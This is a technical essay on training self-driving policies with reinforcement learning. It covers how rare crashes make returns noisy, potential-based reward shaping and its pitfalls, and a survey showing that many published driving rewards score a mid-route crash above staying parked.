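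The team's own comparison gives this plausible argument little support. The car collided in 35.5% of test clips when it kept each path for two steps, 32.4% for four, 33.7% for eight and 33.2% for 16. With 512 clips, each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

*RAD-2* trains the path generator on local corrections. If the time to collision becomes too short, the program makes a slower version of the path from that moment on and trains the generator to copy it. If the car falls behind and no collision is expected, the program makes a faster version. Training only the generator reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 28.7%, although fewer cars made full progress. Training only the scoring network reduced it to 33.7%, and the complete system reached 23.4%. Local corrections therefore seem to help a good deal, but those for safety begin only when the time to collision falls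 below a threshold, so a following distance that the car chose well before then would go uncorrected.

Another option is to generate the path itself one step at a time. *CarPlanner* (2025) trains such a planner with reinforcement learning and adds a mechanism to keep successive steps consistent, so that the car does not switch manoeuvres partway through.

### Why rare crashes make the return so noisy

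Even perfect credit assignment within each drive would not solve the problem that most drives contain no crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analyze this problem for a policy learning to overtake. In their model, a drive without a crash has a return R between −1 and 1, and a crash has probability p and a return of −r.

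Crashes lower the expected return by pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can come out ahead, because a few more successful overtakes outweigh the crashes. The penalty r must therefore be much larger than 1/p. The variance follows in three steps:

E[R²] ≥ pr²

|E[R]| ≤ pr + (1 − p)

Var[R] = E[R²] − E[R]² ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

If the penalty is r = c/p, where c is at least 1, the term pr² becomes c²/p and the subtracted term is at most (c + 1)². When p is tiny, the variance is about c²/p, which is at least 1/p. In the paper's example of p = 10⁻⁹, both the penalty and the variance must be at least about a billion.

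Even at crash rates close to those of human drivers, a policy's average return is hard to estimate. Suppose a policy earns 10 for every 10 km trip and crashes once per 500,000 km, or once in 50,000 trips. A penalty of 500,000 per crash averages 10 per trip, which exactly cancels the reward, so driving scores no better than staying parked. The standard deviation of the return per trip is 500,000 × √(1/50,000), or about 2,200.

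A developer needs about 2,236² trips, or 5 million, to estimate the mean return with a standard error of 1. Those trips cover 50 million km and include about 100 crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives a general rule that estimating a small probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) samples. Here ε is 10%, so the rule also gives about 5 million trips.

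A smaller penalty reduces the noise but also the incentive to drive safely. With a penalty of 5,000, the standard deviation falls to 22 and crashes lower the average reward by 0.1 per trip. If a more aggressive style adds 0.2 per trip in other rewards but doubles the crash rate, training will favour it.

Fast simulation helps, since a system with GIGAFLOW's throughput could drive 50 million km in under eight hours. But those hours produce only one estimate of one policy, and training changes the policy thousands of times. The algorithm doesn't need a precise estimate before each update, because errors in many small updates partly cancel out. The problem is that crashes are spread unevenly across updates. If each update uses 1,000 trips, 98% of updates contain no crash, and they reinforce whatever gets the car to its destination faster. In the other 2%, a penalty of 500,000 outweighs everything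 else, including comfort and progress.

The problem also grows as the policy improves. If each update uses 1,000 trips, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has about 100 crashes per update to learn from. Once it crashes on only one trip in 50,000, it has an average of one crash every 50 updates. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) prove that if dangerous events make up a fraction p of the data and everything else contributes nothing to the average update, using all the data multiplies the variance of the update by at least 1/p compared with using only the dangerous events. The proof also assumes that the size of an update is unrelated to whether the event is dangerous, which is most realistic early in training, when the network's weights are still nearly random.

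### Subtracting a baseline

A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline b from the return before updating the policy. The update for an action a in state s is then proportional to

(R − b) ∇log π(a|s),

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the network's weights. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

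Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The critic in PPO provides such a baseline. It removes the part of the return that is predictable from the state, such as the lower return expected in a traffic jam. But the one trip in 50,000 with a crash can't be identified from the state at the start of the trip, so the standard deviation in the example stays at about 2,200. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the program has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns.

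### Fewer, longer decisions

The noise in the update also grows with the number of decisions in an episode. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study a double merge, where cars enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side. The cars start preparing 300 m before the 100 m merging area, so at 16 metres per second and ten decisions a second, an episode has about 250 steps.

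They reduce this number with an option graph, a tree-like set of small decisions. The policy first determines whether the car is in the merging area or approaching it, then whether to stay in its lane or move left or right. For a lane change, it chooses whether to go ahead, wait, or push in by driving on the lane marking. It then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear.

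Each of these decisions has its own small network and can learn over its own timescale. The choice to change lanes needs an update only about once a second. Once the car has made that choice, the policy can use episodes of 2 to 3 seconds, or 20 to 30 steps, to learn whom to give way to. In both cases, the number of steps falls by about a factor of ten.

The graph, like a library of motions, limits the policy to the manoeuvres it contains, and crashes remain rare even when each decision lasts longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the method in their own simulator. They present the result as a demonstration and don't compare it with other methods, so it is unclear how much the graph helps in practice.

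*PlanRL* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its policy, trained with PPO, issues high-level commands, and conventional software checks whether the car can physically carry them out and turns them into a path.

### Hard constraints outside the learned policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that learning from reward should not be responsible for preventing crashes at all. They split the policy into two parts:

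π = π^(T) ∘ π^(D)

The learned part, π^(D), turns the situation into a set of "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle. A hand-written planner, π^(T), then looks for the path that best fits these desires. For example, to give way, the car must arrive at the crossing point of the two paths at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds after, the path gets a penalty of 0.3.

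The planner may trade such costs against one another, but it must reject any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. If these hard constraints prevent every crash, the learned part needs no crash penalty. Its returns then stay between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1. This reduces noise far more than a baseline can.

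Like a safety filter, though, the constraints depend on accurate predictions. In the double-merge experiment, the planned path is one second long. A car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes over four seconds to stop, so a one-second check would not by itself keep the policy from following the van at 20 m. A longer check would need reliable predictions of what other drivers will do over several seconds. Liu and Feng object more broadly that formal safety methods depend on assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings, and that rare events make those assumptions hard to verify.

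Constraints can also help train the policy. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, rules override a car-following policy during training when it gets into danger, and the interventions serve as an additional training signal. In a dangerous test scenario with the rules switched off, the policy kept a minimum time gap of 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for one trained without the rules. At 25 metres per second, the difference is 4 m. The effect was larger for very small networks, which drove without collisions when trained with the rules but crashed in every test scenario when trained without them.

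### Practising dangerous moments more often

In simulation, a developer can also make dangerous situations more common. Importance sampling does this without distorting the average. If a situation occurs 1,000 times as often in the simulator as on the road, its result is given one thousandth of the weight. In the earlier example, the chance of a crash rises from 1 in 50,000 trips to 1 in 50, and each crash counts as −500 instead of −500,000. The average penalty is still 10 per trip, but the standard deviation falls from about 2,200 to 71. Around 5,000 trips then give the same precision as 5 million trips without importance sampling.

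This calculation assumes that the developer knows how common each situation is on real roads and has made every kind of crash more common by the same factor. If the simulator has many more cut-ins but no more pedestrians behind parked vans, crashes with pedestrians remain as rare as before. Without the weights, the developer doesn't need to know the real frequencies, but the policy learns to drive as if someone were always about to cut in.

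O'Kelly and colleagues search for dangerous situations automatically. Their program simulates a batch of motorway drives, selects the ones that came closest to a collision, adjusts the traffic settings to make similar drives more likely, and repeats. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, which is useful but far short of the factor of 1,000 in the example.

Feng and colleagues achieved much larger gains with dense reinforcement learning, which trains only on critical states, meaning those where the choice of action affects the expected outcome. Data from uncritical states contribute nothing to the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change it, but they add noise. The method deletes these states and connects each critical state directly to the next.

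In one experiment, the learners were the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car, and they received a reward of 20 for making it crash. The program deleted 99.3% of time steps from the training data, which by the team's theorem reduces the variance of the update by about the same percentage. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but made no progress when trained on the full data.

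Deleting time steps also brings causes closer to their effects. In one of the crashes, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused the collision. The 28 steps in between were uncritical. Deleting them would raise the weight linking the cut-in to the later lane change from 24% to 95%, with γ = 1, as in the experiment, and λ = 0.95.

The purpose was to test self-driving cars faster. In simulated motorway traffic, the team needed about 91,000 tests to estimate a car's crash rate, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles, and needed 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million. They used a simplified traffic model for these trials. A follow-up, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), is also a testing method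 and starts its episodes in critical states.

Applying the method to the driving policy would be harder. To find critical states, Feng and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. That works for vehicles trying to cause a crash. For the car behind the van, the method would discard the calm minute in which the policy made the decision that caused the crash, which was to follow at 20 m. A driving policy also earns reward for progress and comfort, so it has far fewer irrelevant time steps.

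Near misses provide more data about danger than crashes do. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of everyday American driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. The paper argues that adding high-risk near misses makes estimates of crash risk less noisy. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) train the surrounding vehicles to create near misses while the self-driving car learns to handle them. As the car improves, the other vehicles have to become more challenging.

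A scenario's difficulty should suit the policy, because a scenario is of little use if the car always crashes in it or never does. If the car succeeds with probability q, the variance of the result is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 and q = 1. *RAD-2* discards clips in which all attempts earn similar rewards, much as GIGAFLOW's advantage filtering discards uninformative time steps. Filtering out these clips raised *RAD-2*'s share of clips with full progress from 66% to 73% and left the collision rate almost unchanged.

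*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario and uses the prediction to choose the next training scenarios. The method reached its safety target with 59% of the training steps that ordinary adversarial training needed, and its final crash rate was 26% lower in relative terms. Training on replayed traffic recordings did not reach the target within the allowed number of steps.

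Even a well-chosen near miss teaches the policy little if the reward is zero unless the car crashes. For this reason, Uddin (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes rewards that respond only to collisions and lane departures. Uddin uses a form of reward shaping, adding terms that also guide the car when it comes close to either.

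## Reward shaping: how it works and the case for it

A shaped reward is the sum of two parts:

r′_t = r_t + F_t

The true reward, r_t, measures the outcomes people want from a drive, such as arriving without a crash. The shaping term, F_t, guides the policy towards those outcomes. Knox and colleagues recommend designing the two separately and reporting both the true return and the shaped return, because a policy can collect more shaping reward without driving any better. It isn't always obvious whether a term belongs in r_t or F_t. Passengers dislike hard braking, so a penalty for it can be part of the true reward, but a penalty for turning the steering wheel is only a guess about how good drivers behave.

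### Why designers add extra rewards

Suppose a trip requires three manoeuvres in a row, and an untrained policy has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each. If the only reward is for arriving, about one trip in 1,000 receives a reward. If each manoeuvre has its own reward, the policy completes the first one after about 10 trips, learns to repeat it and moves on to the next. In the ideal case, it learns all three in about 30 trips.

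Rewards along the way also come sooner after the decisions that led to them, so discounting shrinks them less and credit assignment is easier. The case for shaping is that a policy with frequent feedback needs fewer random attempts, so it crashes less often during training, in a simulator or a real car.

The claims made for reward shaping have different kinds of support. Adding rewards along the way necessarily shortens the delay between an action and its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping need not change which policy is best. In experiments, some shaping terms have sped up learning and others have slowed it. The claim that shaping reduces crashes is an assumption, and a recent grid-world experiment found the opposite early in training.

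Researchers who review the field still tend to favour shaping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a widespread limitation of current work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that shaping can lower the best performance a policy can reach, but considers it useful until a better method emerges, as long as designers check for side effects.

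### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues' method starts with a potential, Φ(s), a number that the designer assigns to each state to express how promising it is. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The car earns the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

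(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and the sum reduces to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero in the state where the drive ends, the shaped return is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀),

where G is the discounted return from the true reward alone. The policy has no influence over the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The best policy is still the best, and a policy that was one point worse is still one point worse. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other form of shaping term can guarantee this.

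The shaping terms cancel on every individual drive, whatever the policy can observe. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the guarantee therefore also holds for a policy with a limited view. For example, a simulator can compute the potential from an exact map while the policy sees only camera images. On a real car, sensor noise can make the potential unreliable.

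Because the guarantee keeps the best policy the same, shaping can't correct faults in the true reward. If the true reward penalizes a crash too little compared with a late arrival, the best policy will be just as reckless as it was without shaping.

### Distance to the destination as a potential

A natural potential for driving is minus the remaining distance to the destination in metres, Φ = −d. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping term is then the number of metres the car has moved closer to the destination in that step. At 20 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the car receives +2 per step when it drives towards the destination and −2 when it drives away from it.

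Suppose the destination is far to the east and the car circles a square block with sides of 100 m. It gets 100 m closer on the eastbound side and 100 m farther away on the westbound side. A bonus for forward progress, with no penalty for moving away, adds 100 per lap, so the car can collect reward indefinitely without arriving. Potential-based shaping adds 100 on the eastbound side and subtracts 100 on the westbound side.

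Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but didn't punish it for heading away, and the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 m (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping term looks stranger. A car parked 1,000 m from the destination receives

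F = 0.99 × (−1,000) − (−1,000) = 10

at every time step for doing nothing. Driving 2 m towards the destination earns 11.98, and even driving 2 m away from it earns 8.02.

The best policy doesn't change, because parking earns no more in total than driving. A car that stays parked forever collects a discounted total of

10 + 9.9 + 9.801 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000.

A car that drives to the destination also collects 1,000. Its reward per step is higher at first, shrinks as the distance does, and stops on arrival. A car that circles the block back to its starting point collects the same amount as if it had parked for that time. The three cars differ only in the true reward, which goes to the car that arrives.

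Distance alone would not help with the lane change on the 10 km trip, because both lanes are equally far from the destination. The designer could count each lane change still needed before the exit as an extra 200 m. With γ = 1, the car would gain 200 as soon as it moved right, instead of waiting 130 seconds for a reward, and would lose 200 if it moved back. If the designer instead gave a flat bonus for moving right, the car could collect it repeatedly by weaving between the lanes.

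### Why the potential must be zero at a crash

The proof requires a potential of zero wherever a drive ends, including at a crash. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no true reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the second earns more whenever γ is above about 0.10.

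The same mistake could reward a crash. Suppose the designer prefers positive numbers and uses Φ = 1,000 − d. Without discounting, a car that starts 1,000 m away and crashes after 900 m has collected 900 points of shaping reward, which may outweigh the crash penalty. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the crash, the last step subtracts all 900 points.

With Φ = −d, the rule gives a crash 500 m from the destination a shaping term of +500, while an ordinary step forward at that distance earns about 7. The crash has no overall advantage, because driving on would also earn shaping terms with a discounted total of 500. But early in training the critic can't yet predict that future reward, so the policy may learn to crash before it learns to drive on.

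Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. Without shaping, 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 time steps ended in the lava. When they used the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential, the share rose to 53%. Shaping can therefore increase crashes early in training, when a policy is already at its most dangerous.

Time limits also need care, because Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it only reached the time limit. If the potential was strongly negative, the agent then gets a large reward for running out of time. In one experiment in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), some policies got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar avoided this reward by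 keeping the usual potential at the time limit. The final potential then stays in the sum of shaping rewards, but discounting had reduced it to about 4% of its value by that point.

### How shaping affects the speed of learning

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never reach. It doesn't cover how fast the policy being trained improves or how good it is when the developer stops training.

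Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. A good potential therefore gives the critic a head start. Something similar holds for PPO. If V is the critic's estimate without shaping, the corresponding estimate with shaping is V − Φ. Putting this into the formula for δ gives

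δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ.

Once the critic has learned to subtract the potential, shaping no longer affects the advantages. Any benefit comes earlier, while the potential contains information that the critic has not yet learned. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training.

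A straight-line distance can be a poor substitute. If a river lies between the car and its destination and the only bridge is behind the car, this potential rewards the car for driving to the riverbank. In the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared it with the length of the shortest safe path, using ten training runs for each kind of reward:

| Shaping | Average success during training | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
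|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for progress alone | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The shortest-path potential led the policy to the opening, which policies without shaping often failed to find. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. With the progress bonus, the policies went in loops, much like the bicycle.

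The shortest-path potential did worse on an easier grid with a wall instead of lava. When the policy could see only a 5 × 5 area, all ten runs without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with shaping never did. In those three, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal, because shaping added a small reward at every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added a constant to the potential, which turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed for reasons they could not identify.

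Adding a constant c to the potential lowers the reward for every ordinary step by (1 − γ)c. If c is 1,000, the car parked 1,000 m away receives 0 per step instead of 10. The best policy stays the same, but Müller and Kudenko found that the constant can determine whether training succeeds in the available time. In a task where a simulated cart balances a pole, shifting the potential in one direction made learning faster than with no shaping, but shifting it in the other left performance close to zero. In a 25 × 25 grid, even the ideal potential did not lead to success within 100,000 steps when the initial value estimates were 1 or −1, though it did when they were 0 or 0.01.

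*RECREG* (2026) reports further failures in a grid world. With one algorithm, a potential-based method made learning less stable and the final policy worse. With another algorithm, the policy became as safe as possible but earned no reward.

Most of this evidence comes from small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a walking robot, notes that earlier studies mostly used grid worlds and systems with few variables. Route distance probably helps an untrained driving policy find its destination, but results from grid worlds don't show how much training it would save in dense traffic. Saving training also matters less when simulated driving takes little compute, as in CaRL, which pairs a simple reward with a very large amount of training.

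### Temporary shaping

Another approach is to use a reward that would change the best policy, but only for part of the training. Designers often do this with the crash penalty, because the full penalty can teach an untrained policy to stay parked. With 1 for arriving, 0 for parking and a crash penalty of w, a policy that completes a fraction q of its trips and crashes on the rest does better by driving only if

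q − (1 − q)w > 0, which means w < q/(1 − q).

The limit on the penalty w is about 0.05 for a policy that arrives on 5% of its trips and 0.25 for one that arrives on 20%. A designer can therefore start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. If the true value is 99, the policy must arrive on more than 99% of trips before driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked under the full penalty.

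Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, use a schedule of this kind to train simulated motorway traffic. They multiply the crash penalty by

1 + (λ − 1)ρ,

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the multiplier rises from 1 to λ. Meanwhile, a reward for progress towards the goal fades to zero. The standard for arriving also becomes stricter. At first every arrival earns the full reward, but by the end a vehicle that arrives at the wrong speed and the wrong angle earns only 1% of it.

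The progress term is not potential-based, since it divides progress by the vehicle's speed and caps the result. This does not affect the final objective, because the term's weight is zero by then. The trained policy succeeded in 96.3% of 512 real motorway scenes not used in training, but this reflects the whole system and can't be credited to the schedule.

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) tested scheduling more directly. Saleem and Kim trained a PPO policy in CARLA in five stages, with longer routes and stricter requirements at each stage. They also shifted the reward weights away from progress and towards route following, smooth driving and obeying traffic rules. The policy reached its destination in all 20 tests on the longest routes (100 to 150 m). Success fell to 55% when they removed both the stages and the changing weights.

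The benchmark was static, and removing the lidar input made no measurable difference, so the result is weak evidence about driving among other cars. Some shaping also remains in the last stage, which still rewards the car for staying close to the planned line. Saleem and Kim describe an earlier system, CuRLA, that kept its reward fixed except for a crash penalty added partway through training.

Restoring the true reward before training ends does not guarantee that the policy will unlearn its earlier behavior. A policy trained with a low crash penalty may have learned to drive too close to other cars, and by the time the penalty rises, it may explore too little to find a better distance. A potential that changes during training is safer in one respect, because it leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it is zero at the end of each episode (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with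 Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026).

### Penalties for risk before a crash

Much of the shaping that Knox and colleagues found in driving research has no such guarantee. One common kind penalises a car for getting into danger, even if it doesn't crash.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, base their risk penalty on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for calculating minimum safe distances. When the car follows another vehicle, the desired gap is

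r = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the worst case. The vehicle ahead brakes at B = 8 m/s², while the car accelerates at a = 6 m/s² for a reaction time of τ = 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only b = 4 m/s². Leaving out a similar term for sideways distance, the penalty for an actual gap g is

P = [ (g/r)⁴ + 1 ]⁻⁴.

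If a car and the van ahead of it both travel at 25 metres per second, the desired gap is about 58 m. The car's penalty is 0.95 at a gap of 20 m and 0.18 at 50 m. With a weight of 0.5, these penalties reduce the reward by 0.47 and 0.09 per step, while progress can add at most 1. The policy gets feedback about its following distance at every step, even if no other car cuts in and causes a crash.

For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time to collision, rising from 0 at seven seconds to 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. Another penalty depends only on distance, with a desired clearance of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways.

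The team trained policies to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The basic reward covered progress and traffic rules. A fuller one added driving style and comfort, and the complete one also added the risk penalties. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision or off the road:

| Traffic density | Collisions, basic reward | Collisions, with style and comfort | Collisions, complete reward | Off-road, with style and comfort | Off-road, complete reward |
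|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Adding the risk penalties reduced the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, but the share of drives that ended off the road rose by almost 10 points, offsetting nearly half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between keeping clear of other vehicles and finishing the route. Even in the lightest traffic, the best policy collided in about a fifth of its drives.

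These risk penalties are not potential-based. The car loses reward at every step it spends near another vehicle and does not regain it when it moves away, so the penalties can change which policy is best.

In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Wu, Zhang and colleagues used fixed rewards and penalties in a simple racing game. They raised the reward for reaching a new stretch of track from 1 to 1.4 and the penalty for risky driving, such as getting close to the edge, from 1 to 200. The penalty for hitting an obstacle stayed at 600. They also extended the training episodes from 700 to 1,200 steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

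With PPO, the car left the track 5 times in 1,000 test drives, down from 721. The total driving time more than doubled, to 3,706 seconds, but that is still only 3.7 seconds per drive. The results with DDPG hardly changed. A policy trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each possible action, never left the track and had the best safety scores of the three because it chose "no action" at every step.

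A designer could make a risk penalty potential-based by setting Φ to minus the current risk. Without discounting, the car would then lose reward when it closed up on a van and regain the same amount when it dropped back, so the total risk penalty would be the same whether it followed too closely for a second or a minute. The best policy would keep whatever distance the true crash penalty justified, but the car might have to learn that distance from very few crashes.

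Raising the crash penalty may not produce a safe distance either. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this on a pillar-avoidance task. All 30 training runs with a reward term for proximity kept a clearance of more than 20 mm. Only 3 of 10 runs did so when the term was left out and the collision penalty was raised to 50 times the original. The task was far simpler than driving, but a developer who wants a car to keep its distance may have good reason to reward that directly. Distance is then part of what the developer wants, so it belongs in the true reward.

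## How shaped driving rewards go wrong

Few designers of driving rewards keep shaping separate from the true reward. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly used shaping. Two others were debatable, and four used none, including Wayve's lane-following experiment. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and eight of those used shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged using it, and none separated it from the true reward or guaranteed, as potential-based shaping does, that the best policy would stay the same.

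The survey applies eight checks, each of which looks for one problem:

1. The reward includes hints about how to drive, without a safe method of shaping.
2. The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from people.
3. The reward tolerates more risk than people would.
4. The trained policy has a bad habit that earns it extra reward (a loophole).
5. The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about.
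6. Two terms count the same outcome.
7. The designer adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove well.
8. The paper does not fully state the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive.

Knox and colleagues treat problems 1 to 5 as flaws and problems 6 to 8 as warnings.

### Hints that discourage good driving

Most of the shaping terms in the survey reward habits that good drivers usually have. Several penalise a car for leaving the centre of its lane, and others penalise changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on. But good drivers break these habits when they need to. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

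In 2020, Toromanoff and colleagues used a reward in CARLA that gives the car up to 1 point per time step, ten times a second. A lane-centring penalty takes away 0.25 points per step when the car is 1 m from the planned line, so giving a cyclist an extra metre for three seconds loses 7.5 points. A collision loses 1 point plus everything the car would have earned on the rest of the drive. If the rest of the drive is worth 600 points, moving over increases the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Most people would want the car to move over for a much smaller reduction in risk. The drive also ends if the car goes more than 2 m from the planned line, so the policy can never learn to go further around an obstacle.

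Only one of the eight papers discussed such side effects. Its policy drove in a racing game and did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

Terms in the true reward can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues respond that, with the right weights, the crash penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and people would accept any trade between the two. By contrast, a policy that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane gains nothing that anyone wanted.

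### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One of the checks compares two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns, without discounting, for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked:

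| Main source of reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres towards the destination (CARLA team, 2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed at a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Speed in town | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Speed and overtaking on a motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Target speed and distance from other cars | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
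| Speed in a racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The crash penalties are tiny compared with the rewards that build up at every step. The CARLA team's reward gives 1 point per metre on a 1 km route. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crash that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002 points for the damage and 2 points for leaving the lane. In the cyclist example, which uses the reward for matching a target speed, a crash subtracts as much as the car gains in a tenth of a second.

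Given these returns, a policy that crashes halfway through every trip would still score more than one that stays parked. The policies would not normally crash on purpose, though, because arriving scores much more.

In some situations, a deliberate crash earns the highest return. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the collision penalty, the car does better by driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* has this fault. It deducts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision. If the obstacle never moves, a car that waits until the 50-second time limit loses 50 points, while one that crashes immediately loses about 10.

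### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward function can score staying parked above a drive that is sure to crash, yet still give driving the higher expected return when crashes are far too frequent. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, which they call the indifference point.

Suppose that a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 10 points per collision and makes 10 km trips. A successful trip earns 10 points, a trip with a crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked earns 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equal when

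10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3.

The car then completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km with two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. A policy that crashes less often than that scores more by driving than by staying parked. At 1 point per kilometre, driving and parking score the same when the number of kilometres per crash equals the collision penalty in points. American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so the penalty would have to be 829,000 points for the break-even rate to match theirs.

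Two of the nine reward functions ranked parking above the crash. One, for crossing junctions, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per time step. Its indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally, is about one crash in six attempts, or one per 0.11 km. The other, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of one crash per 1.02 km.

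For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by assuming that alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for crowds, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still score more than a parked car.

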